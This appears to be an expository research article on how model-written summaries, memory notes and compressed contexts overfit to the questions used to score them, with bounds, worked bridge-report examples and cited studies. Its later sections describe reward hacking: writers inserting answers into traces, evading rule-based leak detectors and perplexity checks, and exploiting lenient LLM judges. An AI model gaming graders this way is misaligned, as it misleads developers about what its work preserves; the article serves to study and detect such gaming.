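# Overfitting generated summaries, notes and synthetic data to the questions used to score them

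## How generated text is scored by questions, and what overfitting means here

Language models now write many texts that stand in for something longer, such as a summary of a report, an AI agent's notes on its earlier work, a shortened version of a long prompt, or a set of exercises for teaching another model a body of material. Developers often score such a text by giving it to a second model, without the original, and asking that model questions about the original. When the questions are fixed or easy to guess, the text can come to fit them, so that a model working from it answers those questions well and others badly. This is a case of overfitting, which in statistics and machine learning means that a model fits the data used to tune it better than it fits new data.

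### The scoring loop

When a model condenses a twenty-page inspection report on a road bridge into a one-page summary, the report is the *source* and the summary is the *artifact*, a term that also covers memory notes, compressed prompts and synthetic training data. The model that produces the artifact is the *writer*. Another model, the *reader*, answers questions from the artifact without seeing the source. If the artifact is training data, the reader trains on it first. The questions are *probes*, and each has an expected answer. A *grader*, which may be a simple string comparison or another language model, compares the reader's answer with the expected one and gives a score between 0 and 1. There is also a *budget*, here one page, which is a limit on length or a penalty for it. Without one, the writer could copy out the whole report.

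The *probe score* of an artifact $a$ is the mean mark over $m$ probes:

$$S(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g\big(R(a, q_j),\, y_j\big)$$

Here $q_j$ is a probe, $y_j$ is its expected answer, $R(a, q_j)$ is the reader's answer, and $g$ is the grader's mark. If the grader gives only 0 or 1, the score is the share of probes the reader gets right, so eight correct answers out of ten on the bridge summary give a score of 0.8.

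*A Semantic QA-Based Approach for Text Summarization Evaluation* (2017) proposed measuring a summary by how many questions a question-answering system could answer using only the summary. Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth (2020), in *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality*, built a fuller version called QAEval. It picks phrases from a human-written reference summary, and a trained model turns each phrase into a question. A reading-comprehension model then looks for the answer in the summary under test. If it returns no answer, the question scores zero. The choice of phrases strongly affects how many facts the questions cover. In a hand check on 20 reference summaries, questions about noun phrases covered 91% of the facts that human annotators had marked, compared with 57% for questions about named entities (people, places, organisations).

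The reader may also know some answers already, so a probe score means little without the score the reader gets when given no text. *Thinking as Compression* (2026), which trains a model to shorten long contexts, includes this baseline. Given only the question, Llama-3.1-8B, a small openly available model, gave exactly the expected answer to 24% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches answered from Wikipedia, and to 2.5% of those in MuSiQue, which require several linked facts.

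### Why not compare words?

The older way to score a summary is to compare its wording with a reference summary. ROUGE counts shared words or word sequences, and BERTScore compares words by numerical representations of their meaning in context. Both can give a high score to a summary that covers the right subject but omits the main finding. For example, "The inspectors examined the north-east bearing" overlaps heavily with "the inspectors found the north-east bearing seized", but an engineer who read only the first sentence would not know that anything was wrong.

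Deutsch and Roth (2020), in *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, studied summaries in which experts had marked every phrase that expressed the same fact as a phrase in the reference. Matches between these paired phrases accounted for 25% of ROUGE and 15% of BERTScore, on average. Most of the remaining overlap came from topic words and function words.

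*Cmprsr* (Zakazov, Sharipov and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for meeting transcripts compressed with LLMLingua-2, a tool that deletes words. When the target length was raised from one tenth of the original to one half, question-answering accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.42. BERTScore, computed between summaries made from the compressed and the full transcripts, rose only from 0.86 to 0.90. Judged by BERTScore alone, the harsher compression would seem to have lost almost no information.

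Question-based scores have not replaced overlap metrics. *References Matter* (2025), a study of summarisation metrics, found ROUGE in 79% of the papers it surveyed and BERTScore in 44%. But a question-based score comes closer to measuring whether someone can work from the text, which is what a user wants to know. It can also be run thousands of times without a human, so developers can use it as a target for revision and training, and the text can then overfit to it.

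### Overfitting as a gap

The bridge summary exists for some purpose. An engineer planning repairs will ask about load limits, a finance officer about costs, and some of their questions will come up far more often than others. The questions and tasks that the artifact will really meet, with their frequencies, make up the *use distribution* $D$. The score on it is an expected mark,

$$U(a) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,y)\sim D}\big[\,g(R(a, q),\, y)\,\big]$$

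and overfitting is the gap $S(a) - U(a)$. If the reader gets 0.8 on the ten probes and would get 0.5 on what the engineer and the finance officer ask, the gap is 0.3. Nobody can compute $U$ exactly, because most of those questions have not arrived yet; developers can only estimate it.

A gap between $S$ and $U$ can have causes other than overfitting. Ten questions are a small sample, so a summary can score well by luck. Or the person who wrote the probes may have cared about dates while the engineer cares about loads, in which case $S$ and $U$ differ before anyone has tuned anything. The sign of overfitting is a gap that widens as the writer works to raise the probe score. $U$ may also rise, but more slowly than $S$.

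### How the questions reach the writer

Much depends on what the writer has seen, and three settings need separate treatment.

**The writer sees the question.** This is called *question-aware* writing, as opposed to *question-blind*. In *Thinking as Compression*, the writer gets a long context and a question, and produces a reasoning trace at most a quarter or an eighth as long as the context. A second, frozen model then answers using only the question and the trace. If the user then discards the trace, the use distribution is that one question, so the choice of probe creates no gap. A gap can appear if the trace is reused, because, as Zakazov and colleagues note, a compressor given the question can shorten the text much further, but the result will not work for new questions.

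**One artifact is revised against fixed questions.** Someone scores the bridge summary, sees that the reader missed probes 4 and 9, has the writer add the two missing facts, and scores the page again on the same ten probes. Generating fifty summaries and keeping the highest-scoring one has a similar effect, even if the writer never sees a question. The result is *item-level overfitting*, where one artifact fits the particular probes that score it. Each added fact displaces something on the page that no probe covers.

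Zakazov and colleagues ran a similar automated loop with TextGrad, a method in which a language model examines failures and proposes rewrites. The best prompt raised the average answer mark on a ten-point scale by 0.51 for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and by 0.06 for the stronger gpt-4.1-mini. They were revising the compressor's instructions, which apply to every transcript and so have little room for the answers about any one meeting. Such instructions can still favour a kind of content, and the improved prompt for Qwen3-4B emphasised named entities.

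**A writer is trained by reward across many sources, and never sees the questions.** *Mem-α* (2025), a system that trains a model to build a memory, gives the writer the same instruction to memorise for every chunk of text, and a separate model answers the questions later. *Learning to Remember* (2026) rewards each note-writing session with

$$R_{\text{mem}} = \lambda\, r_{\text{tool}} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_j$$

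where $r_{\text{tool}}$ is a mark for valid use of the memory tools, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and $r_j$ is the mark for the answer to question $j$. The last term is simply the probe score. (Rewards of this sort predate today's language models: Arumae and Liu (2018), in *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards*, used one for news summaries.)

Such a writer cannot include the answer to a question it has not seen, but it can learn what kinds of content the questions cover. After training on thousands of inspection reports with probes about names and dates, it may keep the names and dates in a new report and drop the inspectors' reasoning. This is *type-level overfitting*, in which the writer keeps only the kinds of content covered by the training probes, whatever the source. Ten new questions of the same kind can be used to detect item-level overfitting, but not type-level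 overfitting.

Some evidence suggests that the kind of question used in training mildly affects a model. *Less Is More* (2025) trained a compressor on Natural Questions and tested it on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. It did worse there than a version trained on HotpotQA, but still nearly matched a reader given the full text. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) uses "specialization" for a pattern of strengths across question types that results from the training mix. The model in that study selects and uses retrieved memories but does not write them, so the result applies to writers only by analogy.

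### Training on a reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by trial. The model produces an output, a reward function scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Several of the systems above use a variant called *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to DeepSeekMath, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each input the model writes a group of outputs, and each output gets an *advantage*, its reward relative to the rest of the group:

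$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for output $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

Suppose the writer produces four summaries of the bridge report, with probe scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first summary more likely and the last less likely. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that the group average replaces a second model, usually as large as the first, that would otherwise estimate a baseline for the reward. The full objective also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference version.

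GRPO learns from differences in reward between outputs in the same group. If all the outputs succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* ran into this problem with groups of four and all-or-nothing exact-match scoring, which is one reason to prefer scores that give partial credit. *Thinking as Compression* samples eight traces per input and uses the higher of an exact-match score and a word-overlap score.

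Training reinforces the higher-scoring summary regardless of why it scored higher. The 0.8 summary may have kept more of the inspectors' measurements, or it may have happened to use a phrasing that the grader tends to accept.

### Fitting the probes, the reader or the grader

A high probe score can therefore come from a fit to the questions, the reader or the grader, and changing one at a time shows which. If the score falls when only the questions change, the artifact was fitted to the old questions. If it falls when only the reader changes, the artifact was fitted to the old reader's habits. If it falls when only the grader is replaced, by a more careful one, the old grader gave some marks that weren't deserved.

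The reader's habits can be trivial. *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025) describes a summariser of job advertisements whose reward model was trained on English advertisements. The summariser tended to write in English even when the advertisement was in another language. Its instructions were also in English, so the reward may not be the only cause. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimised for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and in a few cases they did worse than the original prompts.

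*Thinking as Compression* reports a counterexample, in which the traces do not seem tied to one reader. Three other readers, given the same traces at an eighth of the length, reached average F1 scores (a measure of word overlap with the expected answer) between 64 and 66, far above their scores with two competing compressors. The traces could still be fitted to the probe, because a trace that simply states the answer would work for any reader.

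Graders reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. Word-overlap graders reject correct paraphrases, so builders of memory systems have moved to language models as judges. *Synthius-Mem* (2026) gives the example of a question about a setback that a woman called Melanie had. The expected answer is that she got hurt and had to take a break from pottery. The system answered that she had been in a serious car accident. *Synthius-Mem* counts this as correct, while a word-overlap grader marks it wrong. But the answer mentions neither the pottery nor the break, so a strict human might also mark it wrong.

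Judges can be very lenient by design. For LoCoMo, a widely used test of memory for long conversations, the judge prompt reproduced in *ERSkill* (2026) tells the model to be "generous" and to accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic". *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), a self-published audit by Penfield Labs, gave a LoCoMo judge deliberately wrong answers on the right topic for all 1,540 questions, and the judge accepted 62.81% of them. The judge caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, and the wrong answers it accepted were mostly vague.

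An audit in *LazyMem* (2026) seems to show the reverse. Three annotators checked 3,768 judge decisions on the ordinary LoCoMo answers of twelve methods and overturned 294. In 293 of those, the judge had marked a right answer wrong. The two findings would be compatible even if the judges were identical, because *LazyMem* examined answers that systems gave in the ordinary way, while Penfield Labs examined answers designed to get past the judge. Training a writer on a judge's marks shifts the answers from the first kind towards the second. If notes that say only "trouble with a bearing" lead the reader to give vague answers, and the judge passes them, training does not reward the writer for specifying which bearing it was.

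## Why a high score on fixed questions can say little about the text

### A counting model

Suppose the bridge report contains $N = 200$ separate, equally useful facts, and the summary has room for $k = 40$. Each of $m$ fixed probes asks about a different fact, and the reader answers correctly exactly when the summary includes that fact. The reader then has a 40 in 200 chance of correctly answering a question about a randomly chosen fact, whichever 40 facts the writer kept.

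A writer that fits the summary to the probes puts the probed facts in first. Its probe score and its score on a random question are

$$S = \min\left(1, \frac{k}{m}\right), \qquad U = \frac{k}{N}$$

| Probes ($m$) | Probe score | Score on a random question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 20% | 80 points |
| 40 | 100% | 20% | 80 points |
| 100 | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| 200 | 20% | 20% | 0 |

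The gap closes at 200 probes because every fact then has its own probe, so the writer gains nothing by favoring one fact over another.

A writer that picked its 40 facts at random would get about 4 of 20 probes right, a score of 20%, yet its summary would be exactly as useful as the one that scored 100%. A perfect score on 20 probes establishes only that the summary contains those 20 facts, a tenth of those in the report, and the rest of the summary could be padding.

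Selection alone produces a smaller gap. If a developer generates fifty summaries with random facts and keeps the one that does best on the 20 probes, it will typically get about 8 right. That is a probe score of 40%, while its score on random questions is still 20%.

The model is crude because it ignores the overlap between facts in a real report. An engineer who reads that a bearing has seized, for example, can infer several other facts. A reader can therefore answer more questions from a real summary than it has facts, so real gaps are probably smaller than the model's.

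### When some facts matter more

Now suppose that half of all users' questions are about 20 of the 200 facts, such as the load limit. Each of these 20 facts accounts for 2.5% of questions, and each of the other 180 accounts for about 0.28%. The best possible 40-fact summary contains all 20 important facts and any 20 others, and it answers 55.6% of users' questions.

If the forty probes cover exactly those forty facts, a fitted summary scores 100% and is also the best one available. If they cover only minor facts, a fitted summary still scores 100% but answers only 11% of users' questions, while forty facts picked at random would answer 20% on average. Fitting to these probes therefore gives users a worse summary than random selection would. When all facts were equally useful, fitting made the score uninformative but did users no harm.

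Asking about every fact doesn't solve the problem either, because some facts matter more than others. With one probe for each of the 200 facts, every 40-fact summary scores 20%, even though readers can answer five times as many of their real questions from the best summary as from the worst. The developer has to weight the probes by how often people will need each fact, or sample them at those frequencies.

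Probes that a language model generates may differ greatly from those frequencies. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) tested what such generators ask about by inserting a block of meaningless web-page residue throughout each document. The block contained markup, invented identifiers, numbers and repeated names, but no instructions. Generators from three model families (Qwen, Gemma and Llama) all based a substantial share of their questions on it. The experiment concerned questions for training a model, but a developer who generates probes the same way would run the same risk, and a summary fitted to those probes would devote space to the residue.

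### How many probes would guarantee a small gap?

Statistical learning theory has a standard result for any choice among finitely many options, and it applies to choosing a text of a given length because there are finitely many such texts. *A framework for supervised learning* (Bloch, Davenport and Romberg, 2024) derives the result in two steps.

The first step takes a single artifact $a$ that someone fixed before drawing the probes. Each of the $m$ probes comes independently from the use distribution, and each mark lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of such marks is likely to stray from its expected value, gives

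$$\Pr\big(|S(a) - U(a)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

This does not cover a fitted artifact. As Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, explains, an option chosen with the whole sample in view depends on every item in it, so the marks are no longer independent. The second step gets round this by considering every text $a$ in the set $A$ of possible artifacts. The chance that at least one of them has a large gap is no greater than the sum of their separate chances (the *union bound*), which is $2|A|e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this sum equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every artifact in $A$ satisfies

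$$|S(a) - U(a)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln|A| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The fitted artifact is somewhere in $A$, so the limit holds for it too, however the writer arrived at it.

For a summary of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, $A$ contains $50{,}000^{100}$ texts and $\ln|A|$ is about 1,082. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 with 95% confidence requires roughly 54,000 probes. With ten probes, the formula gives a limit of 7.4, which is useless because the gap cannot exceed 1.

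This worst case is very loose because most of those texts are gibberish that no writer would produce. The union bound also ignores all structure in the set, as Sutherland points out, so two summaries that differ by a comma count as two separate chances of a misleading score.

In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) measured how loose the bound is for short texts. They searched for prompts that make CLIP, a model that matches images with text, work as an image classifier. The search tried every token in a vocabulary of 49,408 and kept the one that most reduced errors on the training images. With 20 images for each of ten classes, the resulting prompts misclassified 2.0% of the training images and 13.8% of new ones. The bound allowed an error rate of 167.5%. The prompts therefore overfit by about 12 percentage points,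 far less than the worst case permits.

One way to tighten the bound is to weight texts by how likely they were beforehand, as *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) recommends, instead of counting them equally. In the version that Akinwande and colleagues use, $-\ln P(a)$ replaces $\ln|A|$, apart from some small terms, where $P(a)$ is the probability that a language model assigns to the text without seeing the sample. This lowered the bound for the CLIP prompts from 167.5% to 63.4%. For a summary, $P$ could be the writer's own distribution when it sees the source but not the probes. The less likely the writer was to produce a summary without seeing the probes, the more probes that summary would need for the same bound.

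Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, optimised prompts for detecting hate speech on a small set of examples. A prompt tuned only for accuracy grew into a long definition, with an error rate of 8.7% on the training examples and 14.1% on new ones. A search that also favoured likely wording settled on "Is this hate speech?", with an error rate of 13.1% on the training examples and 11.2% on new ones. This was one dataset and a handful of prompts, so the sizes of the differences mean little, but it shows how a score on a small fixed sample can rank two texts in the wrong order.

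### What the writer knows about the probes

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, put the writer's knowledge of the sample directly into the formula. For marks between 0 and 1, their result limits the expected gap to

$$\sqrt{\frac{I}{2m}}$$

where $I$ is the *mutual information* between the probes and the artifact, a measure of how much one could learn about the probes by reading the artifact. If the writer had no contact with the probes, directly or through scores, $I$ is zero and so is the expected gap. Only luck in the draw remains, and 185 probes are enough to keep that below 0.1 with 95% confidence. (The same number would do for fresh probes put to a finished artifact.)

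The finite-class bound gives the same 185 when $A$ contains a single text. Between that and the 54,000, the number depends on how many texts the writer could choose among in the light of the scores:

| How the writer arrives at the artifact | Texts to choose among | Probes for a gap below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One draft, no contact with the probes | 1 | 185 |
| Best-scoring of fifty such drafts | 50 | about 380 |
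| Best-scoring of a million such drafts | 1,000,000 | about 880 |
| Any text of 100 tokens | $50{,}000^{100}$ | about 54,000 |

The number of texts enters the formula only through its logarithm, so picking the best of many drafts written without seeing the probes is a fairly mild form of fitting. Revising a text after a developer reports which of the $m$ probes the reader missed is much worse, because the writer could respond to each of the $2^m$ possible reports with a different text. Each added probe doubles that number, so the limit on the gap stays above 0.58 after a single round. For a 100-token summary, adding probes hardly lowers this limit until there are more than about 1,500 of them.

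Reusing a test appears to do less damage in practice than such bounds allow. On Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, entrants repeatedly check their models against a public ranking, and a separate test, used once, decides the result. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined over one hundred of these competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting to the public ranking. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) attributes such results partly to competing models being much more alike than the union bound assumes.

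However, these results don't show that summaries are safe from overfitting, because a summary can store answers and the objects in these studies mostly could not.

Overfitting is limited on Kaggle because entrants get back only a score, and in CLIP prompts because the same few words have to work on every image. When Akinwande and colleagues gave some of the training images random labels, accuracy fell on both training and test images, so the prompts could not memorise the wrong labels. A one-page summary, however, has enough room for the answers to twenty fixed questions, so it can score well even if the rest of the text is poor.

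### New sources, the same kinds of question

Training a writer across many sources removes item-level overfitting but not type-level overfitting, and a small change to the counting model shows how large the remaining gap can be. Suppose 50 of the 200 facts in every report are names and dates, and the training probes cover only these. The writer learns to fill its 40 places with names and dates. On a new report, it scores 40 out of 50, or 80%, on new probes about names and dates. It scores 20% on questions about all 200 facts and zero on questions about loads, causes or costs.

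Adding more training reports doesn't help. It only gives a more precise estimate of the writer's 80% score on names and dates. The bounds above have the same limitation because they assume that the probes come from the use distribution. If the probes are about dates and the engineer asks about loads, that assumption is false, and adding more probes about dates doesn't change that.

*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models that answer questions themselves. It used reinforcement learning to train small models on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Accuracy rose steadily on the kinds of test used in training but stayed flat on others. On one held-out benchmark, OpenToM, the trained models did no better than untrained ones. A writer could do worse, since its budget is fixed and each extra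 date replaces something else.

### Proxy compression

*Reward hacking* means increasing a reward at the expense of what the reward was meant to encourage. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose a general explanation, the *Proxy Compression Hypothesis*. What developers want depends on many features, $z$, but the evaluator receives only a compressed version, $e = C(z)$, and $C$ gives the same score to many different outputs. For example, a flawed evaluator may give equal marks to a valid proof and a fabricated argument.

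In the counting model, $z$ records whether the summary contains each of the 200 facts, and $C$ averages the 20 entries that have probes. About $10^{26}$ sets of 40 facts include all 20 probed ones, and they all score 100%, even if some omit the load limit.

Compression is one of three forces in the hypothesis. The second, *optimisation amplification*, is the pressure training puts on a model to produce outputs that score well and are easy to produce. The third is *co-adaptation*, in which the model and the evaluator can develop the same blind spots because developers update them together.

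The account adds the second and third forces to the arithmetic. The counting model gives the size of the gap once a writer has fitted the probes, but it leaves out training, so it cannot predict which of the summaries with equal scores a writer will learn to produce. It also treats the probes as fixed, whereas a developer may replace them with new ones from a generator that keeps missing the same parts of the source.

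The hypothesis is less precise than the arithmetic because it does not predict how large a gap will be or how much training it takes to open one. Wang and colleagues call reward hacking an "inevitable consequence" of optimising under such compression, which seems too strong. Twenty probes compress a report severely, but they give an unbiased estimate for a question-blind summary if the developer draws them from the use distribution. The estimate becomes biased when the writer's choices depend on what the probes cover.

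Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more precise result about when that dependence does harm. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, the reward includes only $J$ of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. If optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase an included one, and raise its reward.

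One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes whose squares can add up to at most 100. Their total is highest, at 20, when all four are 5. A reward based on only two of them would push those two to about 7.1 each. If the other two fell to a minimum of zero, the total would drop to 14.1.

Unlike their reward, a probe score stops rising once every probe has its answer. A summary with 40 places and 20 probes has 20 places left over, and the score alone gives the writer no reason to empty them, though a length penalty would. The score also gives no reason to fill them with evidence. If a probe asks for the load limit, the figure alone earns the same mark as the figure with its supporting measurements, and takes up less space.

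## Writing the answers into the text

A writer that knows the question can add something to the artifact that the source never states. Suppose the bridge report gives a design load of 40 tonnes in one chapter and a current safe load of 26 tonnes in another, and the probe asks how far the bridge has fallen short of its design load. The writer subtracts one figure from the other and writes "the bridge is 14 tonnes short". Given that sentence and the question, the reader repeats "14 tonnes" and gets full marks.

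This is *answer insertion*, putting a probe's answer into the artifact in place of the evidence a reader could derive it from. The sentence doesn't help an engineer who asks for the current safe load, because nobody can recover 40 and 26 from 14. If the writer had subtracted wrongly and written 16, the reader would probably have repeated the mistake, even if it could have subtracted correctly itself.

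Suppose the artifact states an answer that the reader copies for a share $c$ of the questions. If the writer solves a share $w$ of those questions, and the reader gets a share $r$ of the others right, the score is

$$S = c\,w + (1-c)\,r$$

With $w = 0.7$ and $r = 0.5$, raising $c$ from 0 to 0.9 increases the score from 0.5 to 0.68, although the artifact preserves no more of the source. As $c$ approaches 1, the score measures only how well the writer solves problems.

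A language model often copies its answer from the summary it reads. Xu, Shi and Choi (2023) measured this in *RECOMP*, an early system that compresses search results before a language model reads them. With summaries that GPT-3.5 wrote for each question, the reading model's answer was a phrase from the summary 98% of the time when the summary contained the right answer, and 85% of the time when it didn't. They suggest that a summary written for a question often contains something that looks like an answer.

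*RECOMP* also trained compressors on end-task success. One learned from GPT-3.5's summaries, filtered to remove those that did not improve the reader's answers. In a hand check of 30 summaries, 100% of this compressor's summaries for Natural Questions contained enough to answer the question, compared with 97% of GPT-3.5's, but only 80% were fully faithful to the retrieved passages, compared with 90%. The filter could explain the lower faithfulness, because a summary can help the reader by including an answer that the passages don't support. However, the sample is tiny, and the trained compressor was a far smaller model than GPT-3.5, which could also explain the difference.

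### Training with and without a rule against it

*Thinking as Compression* measured what happens when nothing discourages the shortcut. Its writer, which sees the question while it turns a context into a short reasoning trace, gets the reward

$$R = R_{\text{hack}}\,\big(0.05\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.95\,R_{\text{utility}}\,R_{\text{budget}}\big)$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the trace is non-empty and properly closed. $R_{\text{utility}}$ is the mark for the reader's answer. $R_{\text{budget}}$ is 1 for a trace within the length limit and falls linearly to 0 as the trace overruns a small tolerance. $R_{\text{hack}}$ is 0 if a rule detects reward hacking and 1 otherwise. For example, a trace within the limit gets a reward of 0.81 if the reader's answer is marked 0.8, but the same trace gets 0 if a rule detects reward hacking.

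The experiment then removed one term at a time and retrained the writer, with a target of one eighth of the original length:

| Reward used in training | Exact match | F1 | Length kept | Detected hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 51.79% | 65.42% | 9.90% | 0.88% |
| No utility term | 30.25% | 41.40% | 6.60% | 1.17% |
| No budget term | 58.25% | 71.78% | 36.20% | 1.95% |
| No anti-hacking gate | 61.72% | 73.54% | 10.30% | 71.67% |

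Removing the gate let the writer give answers away and raised exact match by almost ten points, while the traces stayed nearly the same length. Removing the budget term raised exact match by only six and a half points, even though the traces became more than three times as long.

The training curves show the gate closing often at the start and rarely later. *Thinking as Compression* takes this as a sign that training suppressed the shortcuts. The curves would look the same if the writer had learned to state answers in ways the rule does not detect.

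### Answers that pass the rule

*Thinking as Compression* does not print the rule. It calls the gate "rule-based" and gives "direct answer disclosure" as an example of what the gate detects. The writer's instructions also tell it not to solve the problem or "state a final answer". Yet several traces that the paper prints as good examples contain the answer:

| Question | What the trace contains | Expected answer |
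|---|---|---|
| When did Gina launch an ad campaign? | The date, 29 January 2023, and part of Gina's announcement | 29 January, 2023 |
| Who owns a certain performer's record label? | The label's name and the fact that it is part of Warner Music Group | Warner Music Group |
| Does Calvin wish to become more popular? | Signs of his ambitions, and the conclusion that he does | Yes |
| Which of two films came out earlier? | The release years, 2004 and 1965, and the title of the earlier film | That title |

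If the full system's traces usually look like these, its 0.88% hack rate means only that the rule seldom objects to them.

A stricter rule could reject every trace that contains the expected answer, but it would reject some useful traces and accept some that reveal the answer. Gina's date is both the evidence and the answer, so the rule would reject any trace that kept the evidence. The film's title already appears in the question, so the rule would reject a trace that merely listed each film with its year. The trace about Calvin reveals the answer without using the word "yes", so the rule would accept it.

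A better test is what remains when the conclusion is deleted. The film trace would still contain both years, and a reader could compare them, but deleting "The bridge is 14 tonnes short" would leave nothing. Even the 71.67% is hard to interpret by this test, because it counts every trace that broke the rule, including any that gave all the evidence and then added the answer. The paper does not report how many of those traces lacked the evidence.

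### Scoring higher than the full text

On Llama-3.1-8B, exact match over four datasets averaged 57.2% with traces written to be an eighth of the original length and 43.5% with the full contexts. A trace cannot contain more information about its source than the source does, so preserving information cannot by itself explain the higher score. The writer must have made the answers easier to find or worked them out.

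*Thinking as Compression* suggests that compression helps the reader by removing redundant or distracting text, and this does happen. *Clarify, Then Focus* (2026) cites a test on meeting transcripts in which Mistral-7B, a small open model, reached 76.22% exact match from a compressed text and 66.95% from the original. The compressor had not seen the questions, so it could not have inserted the answers. A higher score from the compressed text therefore does not prove that answers were written into it.

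Removing distractions doesn't explain the differences between the datasets very well. In Natural Questions, 19 of the 20 documents in each context are irrelevant, and contexts average about 2,900 tokens. 2WikiMultihopQA has contexts of about 1,000 tokens, and its questions ask for comparisons and inferences across documents. If the gains came mainly from removing distractions, Natural Questions should have gained more. On Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions gained 12 points and 2WikiMultihopQA gained 24. On Qwen3-8B, with traces written for a quarter of the original length, Natural Questions lost 10 points while 2WikiMultihopQA gained almost 30.

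This suggests that the writer was doing some of the reasoning, though the evidence is mixed. HotpotQA also requires facts from several documents, and its scores rose only about 4 points with either model. The writer was also trained on examples from the same four datasets, so it may have learned each dataset's answer format, which would raise exact-match scores.

Another helpful baseline would be the writer's own answers to the questions, produced by reasoning over the full text. If these scored about as well as the reader's answers, the reader might be doing little more than repeating them. *Thinking as Compression* compares its traces with the bare question, the full context and other compressors, but not with the writer's own answers.

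Its results on LoCoMo, the test of memory for long conversations, are more extreme. The target was a quarter of the original length:

| Method | Sees the question | Length kept | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thinking as Compression* | Yes | 1.13% | 41.94 |
| LongLLMLingua | Yes | 22.79% | 43.94 |
| LLMLingua-2 | No | 21.11% | 31.53 |

The conversations were about 88 times as long as the traces, so the writer used only about 5% of its allowance. The reward gives every trace within the limit the same budget score and adds nothing for material the question does not need. Training may also have contributed, because contexts in the training datasets average only about 1,500 tokens and the writer had learned to produce short traces for them.

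One 88th of a conversation may be plenty for one question about a date. But comparing it with the 21% that LLMLingua-2 kept is misleading, because LLMLingua-2's text has to serve every question about the conversation. *Clarify, Then Focus* points out that methods that compress for the current question have to repeat the work for each new one. For a hundred questions, the writer would have to read the conversation a hundred times, and its traces, at 1.13% of the conversation each, would together be longer than the conversation.

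### Penalising a jump in predictability

A developer can measure how much easier the answer has become to predict, instead of looking for the answer's wording. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, while training a model to rewrite maths problems so that other models would solve them more often. The rewriter never receives the answer, but it can solve the problem and put the result in the new wording.

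Their check uses *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among at each token. A judge model computes the perplexity of the correct answer $y^*$, which is $L$ tokens long, given a problem $x$:

$$\text{PPL}(y^* \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{L}\log P(y^* \mid x)\Big)$$

It then repeats the calculation for the rewritten problem $x'$. The penalty applies if

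$$\frac{\text{PPL}(y^* \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y^* \mid x')} > 5$$

The full formula adds a small constant to the denominator. A correct final answer adds 1 and a detected leak subtracts 1, so a correct answer obtained through a detected leak earns nothing.

The check can catch leaks that a search for the answer's text would miss. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a problem about the number of real roots of an equation, where the answer is 7, and two additions that reveal the answer without using that numeral. Given the original problem, the answer's perplexity was 35.81. Adding "It can be shown that the answer is seven" lowered it to 1.10, a ratio of 32.6, and adding instead that the answer equals $2^3 - 1$ lowered it to 2.05, a ratio of 17.5.

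To choose the threshold, Zhou and colleagues tested the check on a mix of legitimate rewrites and rewrites in which they had planted leaks. At a threshold of 4, the check caught 87.3% of the leaks, and 96.7% of the rewrites it flagged contained one. At 10, it caught only 50.2%. They judged 5 to be the best compromise. Leaks from a model in training may evade the check more often than these planted ones did, because the reward favours leaks that escape the penalty.

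The check will miss some leaks however they are worded. Perplexity cannot fall below 1, so the ratio can never exceed the answer's perplexity given the original problem. If that starting perplexity is below 5, the rewriter can state the answer outright without penalty. Zhou and colleagues use "What is 1+1?" to show that the check raises no false alarm on easy problems, because a harmless rewrite gave a ratio of 1.17. But the starting perplexity was 1.26, so the rewrite "What is 1+1? The answer is 2" would also pass. Most leaks in yes-or-no questions would pass too, because the starting perplexity is likely to be about 2. Longer answers are even harder to protect because perplexity averages over tokens. For a three-token answer, the penalty can apply only if the judge initially gave the whole answer a probability below 1 in 125.

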